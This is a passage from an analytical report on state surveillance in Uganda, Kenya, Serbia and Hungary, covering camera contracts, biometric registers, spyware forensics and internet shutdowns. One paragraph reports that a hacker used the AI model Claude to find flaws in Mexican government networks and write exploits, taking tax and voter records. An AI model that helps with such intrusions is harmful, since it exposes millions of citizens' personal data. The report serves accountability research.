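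Ugandan police said they bought cameras to slash violent crime, according to a 2019 Reuters story that South China Morning Post carried as *Uganda spends US$126 million on surveillance system with facial recognition from Huawei*. Another version of the story, BusinessLIVE's *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019), explained why the system might not do so. Uganda had 400 prosecutors for 42 million people, and defendants waited four years for a hearing, so identifying more suspects would mostly have added to the backlog.

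### What a purchase does not prove

A signed contract shows that a government agreed to pay for something, and usually what the vendor promised, but not whether the cameras still have power, whether the police renewed the software licence, which photographs the software searches, or whose names are on the watchlist. *Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China to Developing Countries* warned that the number of purchases does not show how the technology is used, because the same camera can serve road safety or political control.

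The 2026 study also makes claims about how governments use the equipment they buy, and the evidence for these claims varies in strength. In Mozambique, cameras reportedly stand in places where the opposition is strong. An outsider can check that with a map, but opposition strongholds are often also large, crowded cities, where any police force would put cameras. In Zimbabwe, government critics fear that the police use face recognition on them, which is evidence of a chilling effect but not of the practice itself. CMS reports that the Kenyan authorities used surveillance on activists during the protests of 2024 and 2025, and that several activists were later abducted. Investigators would need phone records or testimony from inside the police to know whether a camera, an informer or a telephone company led the abductors to the activists.

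Gagliardone's *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa* (2020) similarly distinguishes concerns based on documented abuse from those based on assumptions about China. The distinction affects who should answer for misuse. Nyabiage's *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa with ZTE, Hikvision and Huawei* reports that Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries, but CMS lists South Korean, Russian, Emirati, Israeli, French and American firms among their competitors, and Egypt has bought a safe city package from the American company Honeywell. Jili's *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short* (2026) argues that the American focus on China as an exceptional threat obscures this wider trade in intrusive tools. A government that lost access to Hikvision could buy elsewhere, though at a higher price and perhaps without the loan.

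### How one number joins several registers

States hold many records that could help identify people in a camera recording, but each is of limited use on its own. Phone company records can show that a SIM card was in a certain district at four o'clock. The electoral roll shows where a person votes, and the vehicle register shows who owns a car.

A key is a piece of information that appears in two registers and identifies the same person in both. The simplest is a national identification number. If it appears in both the SIM register and the identity register, an officer with a phone number can look up the owner's identification number, and from that the owner's name, photograph and home address. A clerk with access to both databases could do this by hand, without AI.

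A fingerprint or a face can also link a person to their records, and people cannot leave either at home. Taking a fingerprint normally requires contact with a scanner or a surface, while a camera can capture a face without contact. Once software has matched a stranger's picture to a record, as in Georgia, ordinary database queries can use the identification number in that record to find other records about the person.

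Searching a register produces false alarms, as scanning a crowd does, because the software compares the stranger's face with every photograph in the register. If a register holds 20 million photographs and the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons, a single search returns about 20 wrong people, along with the right one if the picture is good enough.

Other registers can remove most of those errors. Suppose that one adult in 50 had a phone near the march that afternoon. If the police discard every candidate whose phone was elsewhere, an average of 0.4 of the 20 wrong candidates remain alongside the marcher. Linking registers can therefore make a mediocre face recognition system usable. But a marcher who left her phone at home drops off the list, and a lookalike who was shopping nearby stays on it.

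### Uganda's registers and cameras

Uganda has all the parts of such a system, although the public record does not show how many of them the police have connected. The table lists the main registers.

| Register | What identifies a person in it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| National identity register | Identification number, photograph, fingerprints | Name, family, place of origin |
| SIM card registration | Phone number, identification number, fingerprints | Calls and the phone's location |
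| Voter roll | Photograph, fingerprints | Polling station |
| Driving licences and vehicles | Photograph, licence number, number plate | Ownership of a car or motorcycle |
| Police cameras | Face, number plate | Place and time |

Some links between Uganda's databases are official policy. SIM card registration is compulsory and biometric, and the government has tied it to the national identity card, according to Biometric Update's *Fresh concerns over impact of Uganda's expanding digital surveillance*. The Electoral Commission built its roll for the 2016 election from data officials had collected for identity cards. Exceptions for security and criminal investigation in Ugandan law make further links easy to justify.

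Uganda's government hired Huawei in 2018 to install cameras covering the major cities and highways for more than $126 million, with no judicial oversight, according to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice at New York University. Techpoint Africa, a news site, reported in 2019 that about 2,500 of a planned 3,200 cameras were in place in Kampala. The Observer, a Ugandan newspaper, gives 1,800 for the Kampala project, citing a report on digital surveillance. Huawei gives the same number for Nairobi, so the report may have confused the two cities.

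The Ugandan police have been more open about face recognition than the Georgian police. In a statement quoted by The Irish Times, they said that face recognition and artificial intelligence were already part of policing. The police had an interest in making criminals believe this, but their statement is still better evidence that face recognition had been switched on than a contract would be.

There is less evidence about whom the cameras have been used against. Opposition politicians in Uganda predicted in 2019 that the police would use them against demonstrators. After protests in November 2020 over the arrest of the presidential candidate Bobi Wine, the news site Quartz reported that the police said camera footage had helped them trace suspects. The police had arrested more than 800 people but did not say how many had been identified by the software and how many had been recognised by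 officers on recordings. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan intelligence officers spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. That allegation concerned intercepted communications, not the cameras.

### The voter kits that failed

Uganda held a general election on 15 January 2026, two days after the government shut down the internet. The Observer (2026) reports that the Electoral Commission had bought 109,142 biometric voter verification kits for 268.38 billion shillings (about $75 million). Each of the 50,739 polling stations was to have two. The kits stored data from the voter roll and checked each voter's fingerprint or face against it, to prevent people from voting twice or under another name.

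The kits did not start at many stations. Officials in one part of Kampala told voters that they were waiting for an activation code, and 17 polling stations in Wakiso district received none of their 34 machines. Observers found no working kits in most of the 488 polling stations they visited, according to the AU–COMESA–IGAD Election Observation Mission's *Preliminary Statement* (2026). Voting began three hours late on average. The commission told officials to use the paper register instead, and the observers noticed that queues moved faster with paper than with the few working kits.

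Nobody has published a convincing explanation for the failure of Uganda's biometric voter verification machines. The minister for information technology told parliament that the machines had a software fault, which technicians eventually fixed, according to Parliament of Uganda's *Gov't to present statement on failure of voter verification machines*. Unnamed sources told Nile Post that the only failures were logistical and that the kits had worked in 16 districts, out of well over a hundred in the country (*EC Says BVVK Machines Worked in 16 Districts, Faults Logistical Challenges*, 2026). President Yoweri Museveni suspected sabotage by electoral commission staff, which the commission's chairman dismissed, according to the German international broadcaster DW (2026). The machine could not read Museveni's own fingerprints on either hand and admitted him by his face. Fingerprint readers often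 have trouble with the worn skin of old people and manual workers, which is one reason buyers want a second biometric.

The failure of the voter kits is weaker evidence about police surveillance than it might seem. The kits needed tens of thousands of devices, batteries, operators and codes to work at seven o'clock on the same morning, whereas a police analyst needs only one copy of the database and one computer to search the photographs. *Voter machine failure* (Etukuri, Kiwuuwa and Karugaba, 2026) reports the commission's chairman as saying that the kits took their data from the national voters register. That register remained intact when the kits broke down.

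Unwanted Witness, a Ugandan privacy group, warned that patchy enforcement of the country's data protection law also put the personal and biometric data of millions of voters at risk during the election (Entebbe News, 2026). The authorities did use the Data Protection and Privacy Act during the campaign, but against an election monitor who had criticized the security forces' role in politics. According to the International Commission of Jurists' *Uganda*, prosecutors charged her with unlawfully disclosing personal data, and she obtained bail only after the vote.

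### The case for biometric registers

Both governments and pro-democracy activists have sought these registers. In Uganda, activists had pressed for biometric checks to prevent rigging, as DW noted after the kits failed. Election fraud also harms people, and voter rolls full of dead or invented names are a common means of committing it.

Registers can also catch fraud within the state. In 2016 Nigeria's finance ministry said it had removed nearly 24,000 "ghost workers", people who drew salaries without holding a job, after comparing the payroll with the numbers that Nigerian banks assign to customers using their biometrics. The figure is the ministry's own, but the method is sound because a person who draws three salaries has the same number on all three payroll entries.

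The strongest evidence on services comes from a trial in Andhra Pradesh, India, where officials introduced biometric smartcards for welfare payments in randomly chosen areas first (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016). In those areas, workers on a public employment scheme received their wages faster, and middlemen took less of the money. But the gains depend on everyone having the right document. In Uganda, researchers from the New York University centre and two local groups estimated in 2021 that up to a third of adults had no national identity card, and described officials turning older people and pregnant women away from payments and clinics.

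A welfare office only has to confirm that the person at the counter is the person on record. It can compare her fingerprint with a template stored on her card, and it never needs to find an unknown face among millions. A state could therefore have most of the benefits of biometric ID without letting the police search the register, or without building a central biometric database at all. Few governments have an incentive to choose either option, because a searchable central database is useful to the interior ministry.

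### Kenya's courts and the missing assessment

Kenya openly tried to link its registers. A 2018 amendment created a national identity system, better known as Huduma Namba ("service number"), that would give each person a single number and keep biometrics in one central database. Officials registered more than 35 million people in spring 2019, before Kenya had a data protection law.

The Nubian Rights Forum, which represents a minority whose members have long struggled to obtain identity papers, and other groups challenged the scheme. In January 2020 three High Court judges rejected the collection of DNA and home GPS coordinates. They ruled that the rest could continue only after the state adopted a comprehensive regulatory framework.

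In November 2020 the government began to issue cards. The Katiba Institute, which litigates on the constitution, and the law professor Yash Pal Ghai went to court. Section 31 of the Data Protection Act requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people and how to reduce them, before any processing likely to put their rights at high risk. The government had not done one. It argued that the Act could not apply to data it had collected before the Act existed.

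On 14 October 2021 Justice Jairus Ngaah rejected that argument. The constitution had protected privacy since 2010, and he held that an Act passed to give effect to that right also covered the earlier collection. He quashed the decision to issue the cards and ordered the government to complete an assessment first. The data protection authority had not stopped the cards, and the commissioner was only an interested party in the case. Her inaction is partly excusable because she had taken office just days before the roll-out began, but the case shows why a court that anyone can approach is useful when the authority is new, weak or unwilling.

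After William Ruto became president in 2022, his government replaced Huduma Namba with a similar scheme called Maisha Namba ("life number"). The Katiba Institute sued again over the impact assessment, and the High Court suspended the new scheme in December 2023. The court allowed it to proceed in February 2024, then halted it again for a few weeks that summer in a separate case. The government has since issued the new cards in large numbers.

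The litigation forced the state to consider the risks of a central register and delayed its creation, but did not prevent it. An assessment by the officials who run the register might also reveal little about the police. A police force that searched the register for faces could argue that the national security exemption relieved it of any duty to produce an assessment.

### When a register changes hands

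An assessment can consider only the uses and users that its writers foresee. In Afghanistan, the United States and other donors helped the government build biometric systems to vet recruits and stop commanders from claiming pay for soldiers who did not exist. MIT Technology Review reported in August 2021 that the payroll system alone held about half a million records on soldiers and police, including relatives' names, with no policy for deleting any of them. The Taliban took Kabul that month. Human Rights Watch reported in March 2022 that the Taliban controlled several of these systems, and interviewed a former commander whose fingerprints and irises the Taliban had scanned in detention. The number of people the Taliban have found this way is unknown.

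A hybrid regime can change hands through an election or a purge, and the next interior minister inherits the database. Hackers can also steal the data. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that a hacker had used Anthropic's model Claude to find weaknesses in Mexican government networks and write programs to exploit them. Gambit Security, the Israeli company that discovered the breach, said the hacker had taken about 150 gigabytes of data, including tax and voter records. It counted 195 million taxpayer records, more than Mexico has inhabitants, so the files must include businesses, dead people or duplicates. Some of the agencies disputed that anyone had broken in, and Anthropic said it had banned the accounts involved.

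A thief who copies several registers that share an identification number can link them as easily as the state can. Mexico could replace its officials' stolen passwords within days, but citizens cannot change their fingerprints if the templates leak from an identity register.

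## Spyware and phone extraction

Cameras and identity registers can show who was in a street, but not what people said to each other. Many of those conversations are in encrypted chats, which police can read only by getting into a participant's phone with spyware or an extraction tool. Agencies seldom announce using either, so most public evidence comes from laboratories that examine the phones of people who suspect they were targeted. Amnesty International's Security Lab and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, made the main findings in Serbia and Kenya.

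### What a phone's logs can prove

A phone records when somebody switches it on, plugs in a cable, installs an app or turns off a security setting. Investigators copy these logs with the owner's consent and compare them with the owner's account of the day. If an app was installed while the owner was in an interview room and the phone was in a police locker, somebody else installed it.

Investigators identify the software by comparing it with known samples. If they recover the file, they compute its hash, a short code that in practice only an identical file will produce. They look up the server to which the app sends data. They can also check the app's signing certificate, which Android requires. Two apps signed with the same key come from the same source or from people who share the key. The company name on a certificate is weaker evidence, because whoever makes the certificate can enter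 any name.

A match with known spyware can be close to certain, but finding nothing is much weaker evidence that a phone is clean, because outside investigators cannot access many of Android's deeper records. In July 2022, Ivan Bjelić, a Serbian environmental activist, received missed calls from numbers that could not exist, and his battery then drained quickly. Amnesty's researchers thought these signs were consistent with an attack that infects a phone without any action by its owner, but they could not tell whether one had happened.

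The laboratories also examine only the phones that worried people bring them, so their results can show that a state agency used spyware or extraction tools, but not how often it does so.

### Serbia: two tools on one phone

On 21 February 2024, Serbian traffic police stopped Slaviša Milanov, a journalist who covers local politics and public spending, and took him to a police station for alcohol and drug tests. At the officers' request, he switched off his phone and left it at reception. Both tests were negative. Two men in plain clothes then questioned him about his work and who funded his news site. Amnesty International's *A Digital Prison* (2024) reconstructs what happened to the phone in the meantime.

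| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 11:10 | Milanov leaves the phone at reception |
| 11:31 | A process crashes in a way typical of Cellebrite's unlocking method |
| 11:53 | The phone restarts, apparently after somebody has obtained its passcode |
| 11:56 | Somebody gives the file manager permission to install apps |
| 12:40 | A spyware app tries to contact its server |
| 12:48 | Somebody copies a Cellebrite program called "falcon" onto the phone |
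| About 13:40 | Milanov gets the phone back |

Cellebrite is an Israeli company whose UFED equipment unlocks phones and copies their contents. Milanov never gave anyone his passcode. Amnesty found an identical copy of "falcon" on Bjelić's phone, which police had searched in December 2023, and the name also appears in a leaked Cellebrite manual. Elsewhere, Amnesty's report gives two different times for when Milanov's phone was returned, 13:27 and about 14:40, but this does not affect the main finding because the spyware was already running at 12:40.

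The spyware was new to the researchers, who named it NoviSpy. It consists of two apps. One collects contacts, call records and text messages and can record through the microphone. The other tracks the phone's location, uses its camera and takes screenshots, which can capture encrypted Signal messages when they are displayed on the screen.

An activist from Krokodil, an organisation that supports Ukrainians and Russian dissidents in Serbia, provided the clearest evidence. On 1 October 2024 the activist went to the Security Information Agency (BIA) to discuss intruders who had torn down the Ukrainian flag in Krokodil's office. The activist left the phone in a jacket outside the interview room. Its logs show that somebody connected it to a computer at 10:24 and had installed both apps by 10:28. NoviSpy was still running when the researchers examined the phone, and they recovered its screenshots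 of the activist's emails and messages.

Nikola Ristić was organising a protest over the deadly collapse of a station canopy in Novi Sad when BIA officers took him in on 3 November 2024. His phone contains traces of Cellebrite's unlocking method, followed about an hour later by NoviSpy. While a BIA officer had the unlocked phone of Ivan Milosavljević Buki, an environmental activist, somebody tried to install two apps on it, but the attempt failed when Google's built-in protection asked for a passcode or fingerprint. The summary of Amnesty's report lists four people with NoviSpy on their phones, but its detailed accounts describe three infections and this failed attempt.

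The total number of targets is probably much higher. Each copy of NoviSpy has a user number, which was 621 in the Krokodil activist's copy and 644 in Ristić's, a month later. If the numbers run in order, the operators created about 23 copies in that month. They may not have used them all, and Amnesty accepts that some may have been for genuine criminal investigations.

### From the product to the agency

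Identifying a spyware product does not establish who used it, but in Serbia the evidence against the BIA is unusually good because its staff were careless. One NoviSpy app sent data to an address in the same block of 64 internet addresses as the agency's public website. Citizen Lab had already linked that exact address to a BIA employee, whose name was part of the name of a computer there. That employee had corresponded with the Italian spyware vendor Hacking Team in 2012. According to public caller-identification databases, a phone number left in NoviSpy's settings also appears to belong to the same person.

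Some of these links would be weak alone, because caller-identification databases contain mistakes and anyone can write somebody else's number into a program. But an outsider trying to frame the BIA would also have needed to receive the stolen data at the agency's own address and handle people's phones during its interviews. Amnesty's "high confidence" that the BIA was responsible is therefore reasonable. Google separately confirmed that both apps were malicious and removed them from other phones. A specialist at Human Rights Watch judged the methods sound, although he reviewed a draft of the report and not the original data.

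Operators can install Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, without touching the phone, so it leaves less evidence than tools that require physical access. In October 2023 Apple warned two members of Serbian think tanks about a possible state attack. Amnesty, and separately Access Now and Citizen Lab, found signs that someone had targeted both phones within minutes of each other that August. Amnesty later identified the spyware as Pegasus but could not establish whether the attacks had succeeded.

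The case against the Serbian state rests on inference. NSO says it sells only to governments, and no other government seems likely to want to spy on these people. NSO would not discuss its customers, but it called Serbia "significantly democratic and free", citing figures that included the country's score of 6.33 in the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index for 2023. V-Dem classifies Serbia as an electoral autocracy.

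According to records, Norway paid for Serbia's Cellebrite equipment under a project worth at least $678,688, meant to help the interior ministry fight organised crime and prepare Serbia for EU membership. A United Nations agency, UNOPS, managed the purchase. The Norwegian embassy halted the delivery in 2018 over worries about data security and let it proceed in 2019 after the interior ministry promised to cooperate. In December 2024 the Norwegian foreign ministry called the alleged misuse "alarming". Cellebrite said that its tools do not install spyware and promised to investigate, and it later cut off some Serbian customers.

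### What Serbia's institutions did

Amnesty International sent its findings to the interior ministry and the BIA before publication and received no comment. UN human rights experts wrote to the government in April 2025 about surveillance and other pressure on activists. The government's formal reply did not include the information they had requested, according to the Belgrade Centre for Human Rights' *Serbia Illegally Spying on Its Citizens, Institutions Remain Silent* (2025).

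Serbia's data protection commissioner can demand any information from the police and the intelligence services, issue warnings and ask them to stop processing data. In December 2024 ten organisations asked the commissioner to inspect both services. They also asked the ombudsman to open an inquiry and filed a criminal complaint against unidentified officers with the cybercrime prosecutor. By June 2025 they knew of no action by the commissioner, the ombudsman or the prosecutor.

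The authority's published selection of its work in 2025 does not suggest an urgent interest in spyware or phone extraction. The Commissioner for Information of Public Importance and Personal Data Protection (2026) lists cases about employers who tracked company cars, a school with cameras in two classrooms, and personal data on notice boards, but none about spyware or phone extraction. An unfinished inspection of an intelligence service might not appear in such a book, so the omission does not prove inaction. But the authority can legally inspect the police, and in May 2023 it announced a special inspection of the interior ministry, according to DataGuidance's *Serbia* (2023).

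Judges should have been involved earlier. The BIA needs a warrant from Belgrade's Higher Court for secret surveillance on national security grounds. Police need a judge's approval to copy data from a phone as evidence, but Serbian courts have ruled that such a search is not a special measure, so the stricter safeguards for secret surveillance do not apply. Bjelić's case shows how much this permits. Officers gave him a written order to unlock his phone, used Cellebrite's equipment on it, and told him they had found nothing incriminating.

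Serbian courts can also exclude unlawfully obtained evidence, and Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a legal guide, notes that NoviSpy's data could not be used in legal proceedings. This protects defendants but not people whom the state never puts on trial, and none of the people whose phones Amnesty found opened with Cellebrite's tools faced charges. An agency that wants to know who will organise the next march can use the data without presenting it in court.

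NoviSpy was found again a year after Amnesty had published ways to detect it. In late 2025 the news organisation BIRN and the SHARE Foundation, a digital rights group, found that the BIA had installed it on the phones of four farmers and environmental activists while they were detained, according to Građanske inicijative's *Three Freedoms Under the Magnifying Glass* (2025). Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2026), a submission to the EU, reported in May 2026 that the BIA was still inviting protesters to "informational interviews", during which several of the earlier infections had taken place, and listed the lack of accountability for spyware among its concerns.

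### Kenya: phones in police custody

On 2 May 2025 Kenyan police arrested four filmmakers in Nairobi and took their phones, computers and storage devices. They accused the four of involvement in *Blood Parliament*, a BBC documentary about the killing of protesters by security forces in June 2024. The BBC said none of them had worked on it. Police released the filmmakers the next day without charge but kept the devices until 10 July.

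*Spyware installed on Kenyan filmmakers' phones in police custody* (Committee to Protect Journalists, 2025) reports that Citizen Lab found FlexiSPY on two of the phones and dated its installation to about 21 May. FlexiSPY's maker sells it to parents and employers. The software can record calls, read messages, track the phone's location and listen through the microphone. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quotes Citizen Lab's John Scott-Railton as saying that FlexiSPY is easier to detect than expensive spyware made for states but has similar capabilities.

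Anyone can buy FlexiSPY, so finding it on a phone does not implicate a government. The evidence against the Kenyan police is the installation date, 19 days into the ten weeks they held the phones. Either someone with access to seized property installed it or the police let the phones out of their control. The police could largely settle the matter by producing the custody record that shows who handled the phones around 21 May. They and the interior ministry did not immediately answer the Committee to Protect Journalists' questions.

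Two months after the filmmakers' arrest, police detained Boniface Mwangi, an activist who plans to run for president in 2027. They raided his home and office on 19 July 2025 and seized his devices. When they returned his Samsung phone on 4 September, it opened without a password, although he says he never gave them his. Citizen Lab's *Not Safe for Politics* (2026) reports traces on the phone, from about 20 and 21 July, of an application that its researchers associate with Cellebrite.

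Citizen Lab had "high confidence" that this application was linked to Cellebrite. People Daily's *Rights watchdog links Israeli phone extraction technology to surveillance of Boniface Mwangi* applied the same phrase to the claim that the Kenyan authorities had used it. That claim is likely true because the police held the phone at the time, but the trace itself does not establish it. Citizen Lab wrote only that the tool could have copied everything on the phone, and the published findings do not establish what the police took or whether they read it.

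The Kenyan and Serbian cases also differ legally. Kenyan police seized Mwangi's devices while executing a search warrant, so a court would have to consider whether the warrant covered breaking into his phone. An ordinary search warrant would not justify installing spyware on a filmmaker's phone before returning it.

The filmmakers' lawyer submitted Citizen Lab's findings to a Kenyan court on 10 September 2025, in a case in which police had repeatedly asked for more time without bringing charges. The court adjourned that day's hearing. A court for terrorism and transnational crime released Mwangi on bail. After an international outcry the authorities reportedly dropped terrorism allegations, but charges under a firearms law were still pending in February 2026. Neither Citizen Lab nor the Committee to Protect Journalists reported any action by Kenya's data protection authority, and the police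 could claim the national security exemption if it did act. Cellebrite did not answer questions about Mwangi, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *Cellebrite (part of Sun Corporation) has not responded*.

### Hungary: an inquiry that cleared the government

Hungary's data protection authority investigated the use of Pegasus spyware in the country. In July 2021, a group of news organisations working with Amnesty International reported that a leaked list of possible Pegasus targets included about 300 Hungarian phone numbers. Forensic tests found the spyware on the phones of Hungarian journalists, among others. In November, a senior governing-party politician acknowledged that the interior ministry had bought it.

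In January 2022 the authority's president, Attila Péterfalvi, announced that the surveillance it had examined was lawful. This may well have been correct under Hungarian law, which still left authorisation to the justice minister, an arrangement the European Court of Human Rights had condemned in *Szabó and Vissy*. An inspector who checked only whether the minister had properly authorised the surveillance could find every case lawful.

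The authority's creation had cut short the earlier commissioner's term, and the head of state had appointed its president on the prime minister's proposal. This history gave the journalists little reason to trust a conclusion based on secret evidence, though it does not prove that anyone told the president what to conclude.

Forensic researchers can find Pegasus on a phone, but only someone who reads the state's files, as an inquiry could, can learn which agency asked for the surveillance and why. The April 2026 parliamentary election gave Hungary an occasion to reopen the question. A useful new inquiry would have to examine the reasons given to the justice minister in each case, test them against the European Court's standard, and tell the people concerned as much as it safely could.

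### Where AI comes in

The infections and extractions in Serbia and Kenya did not need AI. NoviSpy took screenshots and uploaded them, and Cellebrite's tools exploited software flaws and copied files. AI becomes useful afterwards, when an agency has more material than its officers can read.

Cellebrite sells Pathfinder, a program it describes as AI-powered. Pathfinder combines current and old data from several people's phones, so an analyst can map who in a protest movement talks to whom. Another Cellebrite product uses passwords and login tokens from a seized phone to collect material from the owner's online accounts, which may go back ten years or more. Amnesty International describes both products but does not show that Serbian agencies used either. Citizen Lab does not show that anyone used AI to analyze Mwangi's data.

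Serbian authorities arrested or questioned at least 33 people during the August 2024 protests and searched their phones and computers, according to a Serbian rights group that Amnesty cites. If each phone held 200,000 messages, a clerk would take about 1,150 working days to read them all, while a small commercial model could process them for about $20, at the reading speed and token price assumed earlier for text messages.

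An AI search of messages extracted from a phone would also reach people the police had never questioned, because every chat has at least two participants. If a model mistook a joke about storming parliament for a plan, officers could visit someone whose phone they had never handled. This is possible with current software but is not documented in Serbia, Kenya or Hungary.

AI may also help people find the software flaws through which spyware and extraction tools enter a phone. According to Amnesty's researchers, a set of exploits able to take over a fully updated phone can cost millions of euros, which helps explain why the BIA waited until it had physical access to people's phones. If AI made exploits much cheaper, poorer agencies could afford to infect phones remotely, without a suspicious interview that the owner might remember. The hacker who used Claude to look for weaknesses in Mexican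 government networks shows that the general method works, but there is no public evidence that anyone has used AI to develop the tools found in these three countries.

The same ability helps the people who fix flaws in phone software. Logs from Bjelić's phone led Google's researchers to a flaw in the software for Qualcomm chips, which are in millions of Android phones. According to Amnesty's report, they found it in the summer of 2024. Qualcomm released a fix that October, ten months after the police had used the flaw on Bjelić. AI might shorten that delay, but a fix protects only people whose phones still receive updates. Ristić's phone had received none since August 2020, so whoever unlocked it may not have needed a previously unknown flaw.

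## Internet shutdowns

In an internet shutdown, a government orders companies to cut internet access or block major services. This can take millions of phones offline within minutes, whereas breaking into a phone takes time and usually some contact with its owner. Shutdowns are also easier to detect from abroad than spyware, because a whole country's traffic drops out of foreign companies' records.

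### How outsiders measure a shutdown

The quickest sign of a shutdown is a fall in internet traffic. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many of the world's sites, publishes how much traffic it receives from each country, and Google does the same for its own services. A steep drop at the same minute on every network in a country suggests a shutdown order, since most faults affect one company or region.

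Routing data show whether a country's networks are still connected to the internet. Each network announces to its neighbours the blocks of addresses it can deliver to, and if it withdraws those announcements, nobody can reach it. During Tanzania's election in October 2025, traffic fell by more than 90% but the announcements never disappeared completely, according to Cloudflare's *Cable cuts, storms, and DNS* (2026). Because the networks were still connected, the operators were probably filtering their customers' traffic. Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about Iran's blackouts early this year.

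Traffic and routing data do not show which apps work. To find out, the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) collects results from tests that volunteers run on their own phones and computers. Its app tries to reach a website or messaging service and records the step at which the attempt fails.

After Uganda's 2021 election, OONI's researchers tested how the operator MTN was blocking Google's app store. At the start of an encrypted connection, a phone normally sends the name of the site in readable text. Eight attempts that used the store's name failed. After each one, the researchers tried again with the name of a harmless site, example.com, and all eight received an answer. OONI's report concludes that the blocking depended on the name.

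Volunteer tests can mislead, as OONI's *Uganda blocked social media following 2026 general election* (2026) shows. From 17 to 20 January 2026, a worldwide fault made OONI's WhatsApp test report problems almost everywhere, just as Ugandans were coming back online after another shutdown. The researchers therefore relied on results from after the fault and checked WhatsApp's web address, which failed only in Uganda and a few countries that block the service. OONI adds that it has always had few measurements from Uganda.

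None of these methods can show why traffic stopped. The Republic of Congo had two similar outages within three months. On 2 January 2026 its traffic fell by 82% and took about 63 hours to recover. On 15 March it fell to almost nothing for about 60 hours. The national operator blamed the first on a submarine cable. The second began on the morning of a presidential election, and the authorities did not explain it. Cloudflare classes only the second as a government shutdown, largely because of its timing and because Congo had shutdowns at its previous two elections.

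Experts can also disagree about whether a single outage was deliberate. Cameroon lost most of its internet connection for a day in October 2025, while officials were counting the votes of a disputed election. Cloudflare listed the outage as cable trouble, as the operators had reported. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio 2026), the annual count by Access Now and its partners, lists it as deliberate, partly because service returned so quickly. The quick return is weak evidence, because the operators located the fault in equipment on land, which technicians can reach faster than a cable on the seabed.

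Outsiders need documents or testimony to learn who gave an order. A court case revealed how Uganda's 2021 shutdown came about. The telecoms regulator, the Uganda Communications Commission (UCC), said in an affidavit that it had received a ministry's letter on 13 January, the day of the shutdown. In the letter, the ministry said the National Security Council had decided that continued use of the internet was likely to undermine public safety, according to the High Court of Uganda's ruling in *Unwanted Witness (U) Ltd versus Attorney General* (2022).

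### Uganda's election blackout

In January 2026 the Ugandan government denied until the last day that it would cut the internet. On 5 January a senior official called claims of a shutdown "false and misleading" in the Ministry of ICT and National Guidance's *Press Briefing on Elections, Media Responsibility, and Internet Rumours* (2026). The same day, Nyombi Thembo, head of the Uganda Communications Commission, said he had received no instruction to disrupt services. But NTV Kenya's *Uganda government assures uninterrupted internet access during polls* (2026) reports that the government also warned it would step in if people abused the internet during the vote.

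The denials may have been literally true, since in 2021 the decision had reached the regulator only on the day. But the state had prepared for a shutdown. In December it restricted imports of equipment for Starlink, the satellite internet service, according to the Internet Society's *Internet access suspended during elections* (2026). On 1 January Starlink switched off its Ugandan service at the request of the UCC, which said the company lacked a licence. That is an ordinary reason to stop a company from operating, but the switch-off also meant that a shutdown two weeks later would be much harder to get around.

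| Date and local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Starlink switches off its service in Uganda |
| 5 January | The ministry and the regulator deny that a shutdown is coming |
| 13 January, daytime | The regulator's head calls a notice of a total blackout "fake news" |
| 13 January, 18:00 | Operators cut public internet access on the regulator's order |
| 15 January | Ugandans vote |
| 17 January, 23:00 | Web browsing starts to return, after officials declare President Museveni the winner |
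| 18 January | The regulator says social media and messaging apps will stay restricted |
| 26 January | The regulator announces full restoration |
| 25 February | Volunteers' tests still show problems reaching Facebook |

The "fake news" remark came hours before the order. allAfrica reported it while the main operators' networks were still running. At 18:00, traffic at Uganda's internet exchange, where local networks pass data to each other, fell from about 72 gigabits per second to 1. From 14 to 16 January, OONI received no tests from Uganda.

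The order covered web browsing, social media, messaging, video and personal email. It exempted a few services, such as hospital systems, banking networks, tax platforms and the electoral commission's portal. Human Rights Watch reported that the order also stopped SIM card sales and disabled roaming on neighbouring countries' networks. Operators that disobeyed risked fines or licence suspension.

The exemptions worked badly. A local contact who was trying to restore government sites told the Internet Society that many Ugandan services that should have kept running had broken. MTN and Airtel, the largest operators, reportedly lost $6.4–6.7 million in data revenue. Unwanted Witness' *No Signal, No Voice* (2026) estimates that the four-day shutdown disrupted 1.4 trillion shillings (about $390 million) of digital transactions. Many of those payments probably went through later, which would make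 the economic loss smaller.

When browsing returned, OONI found that networks were refusing connections to WhatsApp, and saw signs that Facebook, Instagram and X were blocked. Most other websites worked. The UCC confirmed the restrictions. Most of the blocks ended by 26 January, but Facebook has been blocked since 2021. Internet Society's *Internet services blocked in Uganda* (2026) still listed the restrictions as ongoing after 165 days.

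### Three elections compared

The researcher Juliet Nanfuka notes that in 2016 the authorities blocked mainly social media, for four days around the election and again at the president's inauguration. In 2021 they blocked social media two days before the vote, after Facebook closed accounts it linked to the government. The next evening they cut the whole internet for more than four days.

The 2026 shutdown lasted about as long but was more carefully prepared: Starlink was off beforehand, and there was an official list of exemptions. OONI interprets the combination of total shutdowns and selective blocks as an attempt to get the greatest political effect at the least economic cost. The exemptions for banks and tax fit that interpretation, but a government concerned mainly about the economy would not have cut off every small trader's phone.

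### The government's reasons and the legal criticism

The UCC said it wanted to limit misinformation, electoral fraud and incitement to violence. Violence was a real danger, since riots had followed Bobi Wine's arrest before the previous election. In 2021 the UCC told the court it had credible reports that people planned to use the internet to coordinate violence. It did not have to prove the claim, because the case ended on a procedural point.

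The shutdown also made it harder to correct misinformation. Editors interviewed for *Did Uganda's internet shutdowns during elections backfire?* (ISS Today, 2026) said they could not publish advice online when the voter verification machines failed. Reporters confirmed that police had gone to Bobi Wine's home but could not establish whether officers had kidnapped him, as rumoured. AI-generated footage of a helicopter over the house spread despite the block, and journalists had few means of checking it.

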